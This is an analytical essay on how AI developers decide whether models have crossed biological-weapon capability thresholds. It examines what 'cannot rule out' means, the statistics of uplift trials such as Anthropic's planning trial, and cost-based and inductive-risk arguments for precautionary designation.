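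Philosophers have asked whether "it might be so" is true whenever the speaker lacks evidence against it. In a case from Ian Hacking, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the wreck was at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thinks the mate's claim was false. One explanation is that the truth of a possibility claim also depends on what the people concerned could have found out by a relevant investigation.

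If that is right, "cannot rule out" is a stronger claim than "have not ruled out", because it implies that no suitable investigation would have settled the matter. Record's *Technology and Epistemic Possibility* adds that the speaker must have met a responsibility to look, within practical limits that include ethics, money and available technology. In his example, a colleague who is asked whether a letter has arrived should check the incoming mail before answering that it is possible, but is not at fault for missing a letter that slipped behind a desk. A developer can fairly say "cannot" if it stopped at an ethical limit, such as refusing to have novices attempt a real weapon, but only "have not" if it omitted a feasible trial or ran it with too few people. When Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it said that it was still evaluating the model,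 so "have not yet" may have been more exact.

Lastly, "cannot rule out" could mean that the probability of crossing is at least some stated level, x. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the accounts of what it takes to rule something out. Unlike the other two meanings, it puts a number on the claim. (A 95% interval also contains a number, but it describes how often the method works and is not the probability that this particular model has crossed.)

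The invented models illustrate the effect of x. If the developer began with no view about the uplift and errors in the estimate are normally distributed, the probability that the uplift exceeds 2 is above 99% for model A, about 0.01% for model B and about 35% for model C. With the same data, the developer cannot rule out crossing for model C if x is 5%, but can if x is 40%.

On these assumptions, a model is designated under both standards if the probability of crossing reaches x, and only the value of x differs. With a 95% interval, x is 97.5% under the demonstration standard and 2.5% under the exclusion standard. A developer could choose any level in between, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

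Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stated such a level in the policies behind its biological designations, and neither gave a probability that the model had crossed the threshold when it designated Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. Anthropic requires a model's abilities to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold but doesn't specify how sure it must be that they are. The closest thing to a probability is the description of Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" the threshold, but that wording may be an outsider's summary.

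Intelligence agencies met the same difficulty decades earlier. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls a 1951 US estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed the text, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%. He concluded that analysts should use "possible" only when they could give no odds, and should never strengthen it with an adjective.

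American agencies later defined "cannot rule out" in a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Treverton (2013) reprints the estimate's glossary in *CIA Support to Policymakers*. The agencies used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event that deserved mention because of its consequences, and "might" or "may" when they could not assess the likelihood.

Under the 2007 glossary, Anthropic's announcement would mean that Claude Opus 4 had probably not crossed the threshold, but under Kent's rule for "possible" it would mean that Anthropic could not say whether the model had. Anthropic has adopted neither definition, so its wording doesn't favour either reading.

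### Whether a test can ever exclude an ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that capability tests give lower bounds and never upper bounds, which, if correct, would make the exclusion standard impossible to satisfy. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Further training, better tools or a new way of using the model might bring success, and there is no principled method for telling when testers have got the best out of a model.

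Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first score was therefore far below what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers may overlook an entire way of doing harm, and that a model that narrowly fails each part of a task might learn what it lacks from material the user supplies.

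Model B's upper limit of 1.6 accounts for chance in a limited sample of people, but not for what those people might have achieved with more practice or a better-adapted model. If such improvements would multiply the uplift by a factor g, which the trial does not measure, then the trial excludes crossing only if U × g is below T. For model B, 1.6 × g must be less than 2, so the trial fails to exclude crossing if the improvements would raise the uplift by 25% or more.

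If developers could never put a limit on g, they would have to designate every model under the exclusion standard, which would then no longer distinguish between models. But Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same report in which it left the question open for Claude Opus 4. It must have thought that evidence can sometimes exclude a capability, and there are reasons to agree.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers can put an upper limit on what human attackers could get out of a model, provided the testers are better at this than any attacker. The developer doesn't need to know everything the model could do under ideal conditions. Testers have some advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task, but these last only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart doubt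 that testers in current evaluations can outperform every attacker, but they think testers can probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not states. The concession matters most for the lower biological thresholds, because those concern people with basic training.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a full argument of this kind, called an inability argument, would require. The developer first has specialists work out how people might use an unrestricted model to cause harm, then design proxy tasks such that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out those plans. The model must fail the tasks even after training on them, and the developer must have reason to think that such training reliably brings out any ability the model has. The argument also assumes that the specialists are as good as real attackers at finding plans, and that the model will not acquire the ability after release.

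Proxy tasks are most useful when they test something an attacker cannot do without. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the method to cyberattacks, accepts a proxy task if it resembles a necessary step of the attack or strongly predicts success at one. Anterola and colleagues show that when every step must succeed, the probability of completing the attack is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. This product can never exceed its smallest factor. If someone with the model has a 90%, 80%, 90% and 2% chance at four successive steps, the chance of completing all four is about 1.3%, and it could not exceed 2% however good the model became at the other three. A developer can therefore put an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack by showing that one necessary step is unlikely to succeed, without testing the complete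 task.

This only works if there is no way round the step. If an attacker could try two independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of getting past that step rises to nearly 4%, and a route that the testers never considered might be much easier. An attacker might also buy the missing skill or find a colleague who has it. A low chance of success also does not imply a low uplift. If the same person would have had a 0.1% chance without the model, 1.3% is a thirteenfold uplift. A failed prerequisite can show that novices still mostly fail, which is better evidence about whether the model "enables" them than about whether it "significantly helps".

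The lower-bound argument also requires more certainty than the exclusion standard does. A failed test is stronger evidence of inability the more likely a capable model would have been to pass it. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that an incapable model would always fail the test. If the testers are skilled enough that a capable model would pass nine times in ten, a failure reduces the probability of crossing to about 4%. If a capable model would pass only three times in ten, a failure reduces it to only about 23%. With x at 5%, the developer could rule out crossing after the first test but not after the second. Failing the first test is good evidence of inability, though not proof. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. It becomes strong only with a separate argument that the testers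 would have found the ability, and that argument depends partly on judgement.

A capability is easier to rule out when the model is far from the threshold. If a model fails the simplest proxy tasks by a wide margin, only an implausibly large gain from better techniques could carry it across. This is how Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 protections for Claude Opus 4 but not the need for ASL-3. Its testers were probably a better match for the novices considered at the lower threshold than for the state programmes considered at the higher one, but the model was much further from the higher threshold.

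Excluding a capability becomes harder as models improve, because the case for exclusion depends on the model failing some necessary task. Once a model passes the proxy tasks for every step that testers can safely examine, the developer can no longer point to a missing prerequisite and has to rely on uplift trials and the judgement of specialists.

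## The test results that left the question open

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, the model did well on some proxy tests for biological weapons and poorly on others. In the trial that came closest to measuring uplift, it scored below the lowest cutoff Anthropic had set, but Anthropic still did not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI had less direct evidence when it designated ChatGPT agent two months later.

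### Anthropic's planning trial

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The company hired the participants through the outside firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

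The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's, which gave an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an uplift of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was below the lower threshold and about half the upper one, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

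The small groups help explain why the results left the question open. Anthropic gave margins of ±13 percentage points for the control and Opus 4 scores and ±11 points for Sonnet 4, but didn't say in its account of the trial what these margins measure. The table shows the approximate 95% interval for the uplift under three possible readings of the margins, assuming nine people in each group.

| What the margin might measure | Claude Opus 4 (uplift 2.53) | Claude Sonnet 4 (uplift 1.70) |
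|---|---|---|
| How much individual scores varied (one standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| The 95% interval for the group's average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| The standard error of the group's average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 contains an uplift of 2.8 on all three readings, so the trial did not settle whether the model had crossed that line. For Sonnet 4, the trial excludes an uplift of 2.8 on the first reading only. The result for Opus 4 also depended heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8.

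Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the upper line may have been impossible to reach. An uplift of 5 would have required a score of 125%, five times the control score of 25%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached that. They allow that the scale may have gone higher, since Anthropic did not publish its range. Anthropic also offered another upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it has the same problem, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%.

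With a maximum score of 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4, so the trial may have had no way to show that the threshold had been crossed. This objection matters most for anyone who wants to use the trial to show that. It matters less for Anthropic's decision, which depended on the lower line, because a group could reach an uplift of 2.8 by scoring 70%. The objection also makes it misleading to describe Opus 4 as only halfway to a dangerous result.

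It's also unclear how an uplift in plan scores relates to the threshold, which is about obtaining and using a weapon. Every participant made critical failures, so a group could average 63% without anyone producing a plan that would work. Anthropic considers written trials much weaker proxies than real attempts, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It still used cutoffs similar to those in its analysis of real-world risk, to be conservative. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimate of how the trial's uplift would translate into real uplift.

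### The rest of the evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran several other tests for the CBRN-3 threshold. The table shows the main ones.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks done on a computer, with five attempts allowed | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
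| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level |
| Probing by specialists at Deloitte | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors | Some improvement, with critical errors |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one of the long tasks and scored between the rule-out and rule-in lines on the other. On weapons knowledge, it scored well short of the line and slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 questions. Anthropic considered that test's scoring unreliable because people had graded it by hand. Anthropic also learned little from the virology questions with images, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them.

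Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both long tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model, noting that it was below the rule-in line and citing the evidence as a whole, including its lower uplift and Deloitte's view that it performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had applied the rule-out standard to the long tasks alone, it could not have cleared Sonnet 4 either. The two determinations therefore differed because of a judgement about all the tests together.

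### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI lists no trial comparing novices with and without the model among its biological evaluations of ChatGPT agent. Its statement that it lacked definitive evidence therefore did not rest on a novice trial with a non-significant result. This was normal at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and records a trial for Anthropic only. (Ho and Berg mention one that Meta ran for its older Llama 3 model.)

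OpenAI instead used question sets and specialists' opinions, and often compared the agent with o3, an earlier model that it had not designated. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than the other models but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about unwritten know-how, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

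These scores differed little between the model that OpenAI designated and the ones it didn't. The comparison with experts was also fragile. An earlier OpenAI system card reported that a version of o3 with web access scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. OpenAI later reported a lower score, after doing more to stop the model from finding answers online.

The best evidence of a difference came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI. Its staff found that the agent did about as well as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent got four of ten very hard biology questions right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

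That comparison was tilted towards the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature. It wanted to know whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not. Such a sample can reveal new abilities but can't measure the overall gap between two models. With only ten questions, the 95% interval for four right answers also runs from about 17% to 69%. On two other question sets the agent did worse than o3, apparently because a change to the product during testing made the agent answer after only a few seconds of reasoning.

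OpenAI also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that seldom refused requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help especially graduate students and researchers moving into a new field, because they already have laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even someone with some experience back by months. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so this was weak evidence that the model had crossed it. But the experts also warned about a resourceful, persistent novice, and a few hours of testing could not show how far one would get.

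OpenAI compared these results with expert scores, but the biological part of the system card doesn't state what results would have ruled High in or out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that would require developers to state this. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard also asks for the uncertainty in each score, the number of test runs, any notable disagreement over what the results mean, and what findings would disprove the developer's conclusions. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it.

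Anthropic came closer to this than OpenAI, because it published rule-in and rule-out lines for some of its tests. But it did not publish the range of scores in its planning trial, so outsiders can't tell whether Ho and Berg's objection is correct. The standard is mainly for question-based tests and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. It also covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have run tests that provide little evidence about the threshold.

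### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together represented a workflow relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked for 39 four-hour sessions and received no instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

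The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The researchers had expected 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect (low statistical power). Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models made no difference.

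After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. The model gives a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. The table applies the interval rule to their estimates at uplift thresholds of 2 and 3.

| What the estimate covers | Uplift | 95% interval | Threshold at 2 | Threshold at 3 |
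|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Open | Excluded |
| Completing the core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Open | Excluded |
| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Open | Excluded |

For a typical task, the probability that the uplift exceeded 2 is about 13%, assuming the estimate's logarithm is roughly normally distributed. On this evidence, a developer that accepted a 20% probability of crossing could have ruled out a threshold of 2, but one that required the probability to be below 5% could not.

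The trial also produced signs that the models helped. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions.

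These results are directly relevant to the 2025 decisions because participants could use Claude Opus 4 and o3 with the safety filters off. But participants could also switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the trial does not provide an estimate for any single model.

The study also differed from the scenario in Anthropic's threshold in ways that could make its results too low or too high. Anthropic's 2025 definition allowed the attacker up to a year, whereas participants had 156 hours. Many participants may not have got the best out of the models. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to handle all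 of that, and a model might be either less or more helpful with it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chance of success at these tasks. This evidence is useful because a written trial could not have provided it. But the trial does not rule out a threefold uplift over the whole process of making a weapon.

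### A larger planning trial in 2026

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger written trial, which Amazon and outside specialists ran on an unreleased model. It had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, with about 45 in each of the three biological groups. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and the third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had been involved.

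The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as material if, on at least one measure, the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The model met this condition only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a second round of testing the model was below every threshold.

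Gupta and colleagues report no material uplift for biological weapons. Their rule works like the demonstration standard, so this finding does not rule it out. They also required stronger evidence for each measure because they were testing many at once, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Their main results give the size and significance of the differences but not the upper limits of the intervals.

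Developers' cutoffs can also differ widely. In Anthropic's trial, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group. That margin was nearly four times Amazon's, yet it fell below the lower of Anthropic's two cutoffs. The trials used different rubrics, so their margins aren't strictly comparable.

### Why further testing has not settled the matter

Question-based tests have become less useful because models now do so well on them. Ho and Berg found that models had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of the published biology tests that developers used. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what makes the real task difficult.

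Later models have also had mixed results. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 81% and 94% on Anthropic's long virology tests, both above the 80% rule-in line. But in a separate uplift trial, people using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In the same trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Either the newer model was less helpful, or such trials are too noisy to rank successive models.

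Written tests also don't measure hands-on skill. Sceptics think a lack of this skill is one of the main obstacles for an amateur, along with a lack of access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but doubt that they are decisive, because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters and some people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that developers' tests provide no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that Anthropic was right that it could not rule this out. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports taking hands-on skill seriously. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches things that text does not.

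Planning trials are also limited because nobody is allowed to carry out the plans. Experts in the study by Gupta and colleagues estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, but there was no acceptable way to check their estimates.

Any trial also tests only some of the routes an attacker might take. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, in biology and other fields. One pointed out that researchers have to restrict the routes to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. A larger trial would narrow the interval for the route it tests but would not solve this problem.

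Newer models also come out before a trial's results are published. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had already assessed Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the trial was running, and the researchers gave participants access to both. That kept the trial up to date, but the estimates then applied to a changing mix of models. Anthropic has observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so the delay is longest when a developer most needs the answer.

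Researchers can quickly rerun a set of questions on a new model, but an uplift trial needs new participants. Even a repeat with the same model might give a different answer, because people get better at using models. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed separates two questions that studies often confuse: how much a model helps people now, and how much it would help after several years of practice with such tools. A developer deciding on safeguards needs an answer to the second, but a trial of a few days or weeks mostly answers the first.

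Keeping control groups from using AI is also becoming harder. Search engines now include AI features, and participants can often reach a chatbot on their own devices. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out of the analysis did not change the conclusions.

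*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes giving up on statistical tests in uplift studies. After a trial of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can reveal what a success rate hides, as the step-by-step results of Hong and colleagues did. But a developer with a capability threshold does need a yes-or-no answer, because it must decide whether to apply the safeguards.

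## Designation as a decision under uncertainty

A developer can decide whether to apply safeguards without first determining whether the model has the capability, just as people insure their houses against fire without believing they will burn down. Anthropic later called its designation of Claude Opus 4 a "precautionary decision".

### The cost rule

Suppose safeguards cause a loss of c whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, and releasing the model without them causes an average loss of L if it has.

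| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | c | c |
| Safeguards off | L | 0 |

If the probability of crossing is p, leaving the safeguards off costs p × L on average. The developer should therefore apply them when p × L is greater than c, which means when

p > c / L.

With c = 1 and L = 50, a probability above 2% is enough.

L is an average over everything that might follow the release, including the likely case that nobody attempts an attack. A 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 5,000 gives an L of 50. L should include only the harm that safeguards on this model would prevent. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a trial in which people succeed at a dangerous task about equally often with and without a model. That would be bad news, but adding safeguards to the model would probably not reduce the danger.

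The ratio c/L gives the probability x that developers leave unstated when they write "cannot rule out". In the earlier invented examples, model C had a 35% probability of crossing and model B about 0.01%, so with x at 2% the developer would designate C and clear B. On the earlier assumptions, the exclusion standard with a 95% interval sets x at 2.5%, which suits a developer who thinks the loss from an unguarded crossing would be 40 times the cost of the safeguards. The demonstration standard sets x at 97.5%, which makes sense only if that loss would be about 3% greater than the cost of the safeguards. That is hard to believe of a biological weapon.

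If a developer follows the rule with these values of c and L, an outsider who sees a designation can infer only that the developer's probability is above 2%, so it could be 3% or 97%. A clearance is much more informative because it places the probability below 2%. In practice, outsiders can infer even less from a designation because Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish values for c or L.

The rule assumes that safeguards remove the whole loss. If they remove only a share r of it, the developer should act when p is above c / (r × L). For safeguards that prevent half the loss, that threshold is 4%. Safeguards that prevent less than 2% of the loss are not worth their cost even if the model has certainly crossed the capability threshold. Real safeguards leave some of the loss. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the ASL-3 measures target "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably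 extract long chains of dangerous information, and do not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 still calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible".

The result also depends on whose losses the rule counts. A company bears much of c, while the public would bear most of L. If a company counted only its own legal liability and the damage to its reputation, it might put L at 5, and would then wait until the probability exceeded 20%.

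### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements about it. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner found the same judgement in statistics, where researchers must choose a significance level that the data do not determine.

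Like the claim about the drug, the claim that a model is below a biological threshold could lead to deaths if wrongly accepted. By Rudner's argument, a developer should therefore demand strong evidence before clearing a model.

Jeffrey (1956) replied, in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Parents can have a child inoculated against polio because the vaccine is very probably safe, without accepting its safety as certain. People can also use the same probability even if a mistake would affect them differently, whereas a verdict of "accepted" already includes one person's judgment of how bad each mistake would be.

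Rudner anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 35% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 35%, and so has still made a value judgement. That answer is weak, because someone can be fairly confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her argument relies on the form in which advisers must communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes the claim in its title.

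Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In studies of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, pathologists must classify ambiguous tissue slides before anyone can calculate a result. Requiring clearer signs of cancer before calling a slide malignant makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely. Douglas thinks scientists may consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to require, but may not use them as a substitute for evidence. The specialists who graded plans in Anthropic's trial presumably faced similar choices whenever a plan was vague.

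The three views would lead to different system cards for model C.

| View | What the system card would contain |
|---|---|
| Rudner | A decision to treat the model as having crossed, with the reason: an unguarded crossing would cost about 50 times as much as the safeguards, so the company required strong evidence before clearing the model |
| Jeffrey | A 35% probability that the model has crossed, with the evidence for it. The decision about safeguards would appear separately, as the work of executives or regulators |
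| Douglas | Rudner's decision and reason, plus the judgements made during testing, such as how graders treated ambiguous answers and which errors the cutoffs were meant to avoid. The horror of an attack would not appear as evidence that the model could assist one |

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, is closest to Rudner's. Anthropic wrote that several strands of evidence would make it classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold, but it doesn't show how bad Anthropic thinks each mistake would be.

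Jeffrey's version would be the most useful to outsiders, because a government with different stakes could apply its own rule to the same probability. It would also expose the company to criticism for a number that rests largely on judgement. Someone would still have to decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* notes that policymakers have not settled who has that power. Until they do, the developer both assesses the evidence and acts on it.

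### The case for the exclusion standard

Supporters start from the difference in harm between designating a model too late and designating it too early. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong safeguards should be. In *Risky Business*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Teran praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. She called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies.

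Experience since 2025 supports the assumption that the safeguards are a fairly small burden on developers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". There is also some reason to expect the safeguards to work. Teran reports that OpenAI found that someone trying to make a weapon would probably need to consult the model repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives monitors many chances to notice. Neither company is a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but outsiders could check both claims.

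Acting early also gives a developer practice, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so in 2025. A developer that waits for a demonstration of the capability may have to build its defences after the model has become dangerous.

The case is weaker for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, because the developer could release it without the extra safeguards, keep testing, and add them if it found that the model had crossed the threshold. It would risk only the harm done in the meantime, but uplift trials are slow, so that could be many months. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies.

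### Objections and replies

The exclusion standard can make weak testing look like a finding about the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, described existing studies as nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers had published too little about their other kinds of test for readers to interpret the results. With evidence like this, a developer could say "cannot rule out" about almost any capable model.

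Designation can be defended as a decision about safeguards that makes no claim about the model's ability. On this view, guarding the model is reasonable when tests are poor and the stakes are high. That defense works only if the developer has some reason, other than an uninformative test, to put the probability that the model has crossed the threshold above c/L. A developer that gives a small, weak model a 0.1% probability of crossing should not designate it merely because nobody has tested it.

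Once the safeguards are on, a developer has little reason to find out whether it needed them. For model C, even a perfect test would spare the developer the safeguards only 65% of the time, so with c = 1 the test would save 0.65 on average, and a trial that cost more than that would not be worth running. Anthropic acknowledges that once it has implemented the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing". A clear answer would be worth more to everyone else than to the developer. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case".

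Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate biology. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5, the public version of the company's 2026 model, passes flagged biology questions to an older, less capable model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that trigger this as "(sometimes comically) broad". Anthropic admits that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promises to make the filters more precise.

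This burden belongs in c. If it raised c from 1 to 5, the developer would designate a model only when the probability was above 10%, instead of 2%, and would still designate model C. Developers can also reduce the burden by giving vetted researchers fuller access, though Teran asks how OpenAI's programme will vet people without excluding legitimate researchers. Abandoning the exclusion standard would not remove the broad filters on Fable 5, because Anthropic added them out of concern about novel weapons while holding that the model had not crossed the threshold for those.

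Another worry is that a developer will find it cannot rule out a capability just when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already built its ASL-3 protections when it designated Claude Opus 4. The cost rule partly justifies such timing. Suppose safeguards cost 4 to build and 1 to run. Before building them, the developer needs a probability above 10% that the model has crossed the threshold. Afterwards it needs only 2%, because it has already spent the 4. A model with a 6% probability would therefore warrant designation after the safeguards were built but not before, on the same evidence. Anthropic had also begun building because it expected the next models to be more likely to cross, so the timing was not arbitrary. But the date of a designation may reflect progress in building safeguards as much as a change in what models can do.

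The more worrying case is a developer with serious doubts and no adequate safeguards. It may be tempted to call the model safe because it could not manage the consequences of a designation. In explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described RAND's own highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic weakened its commitments by turning the strongest protections into recommendations for the industry, but this also made it easier for the company to admit that a model had crossed the threshold.

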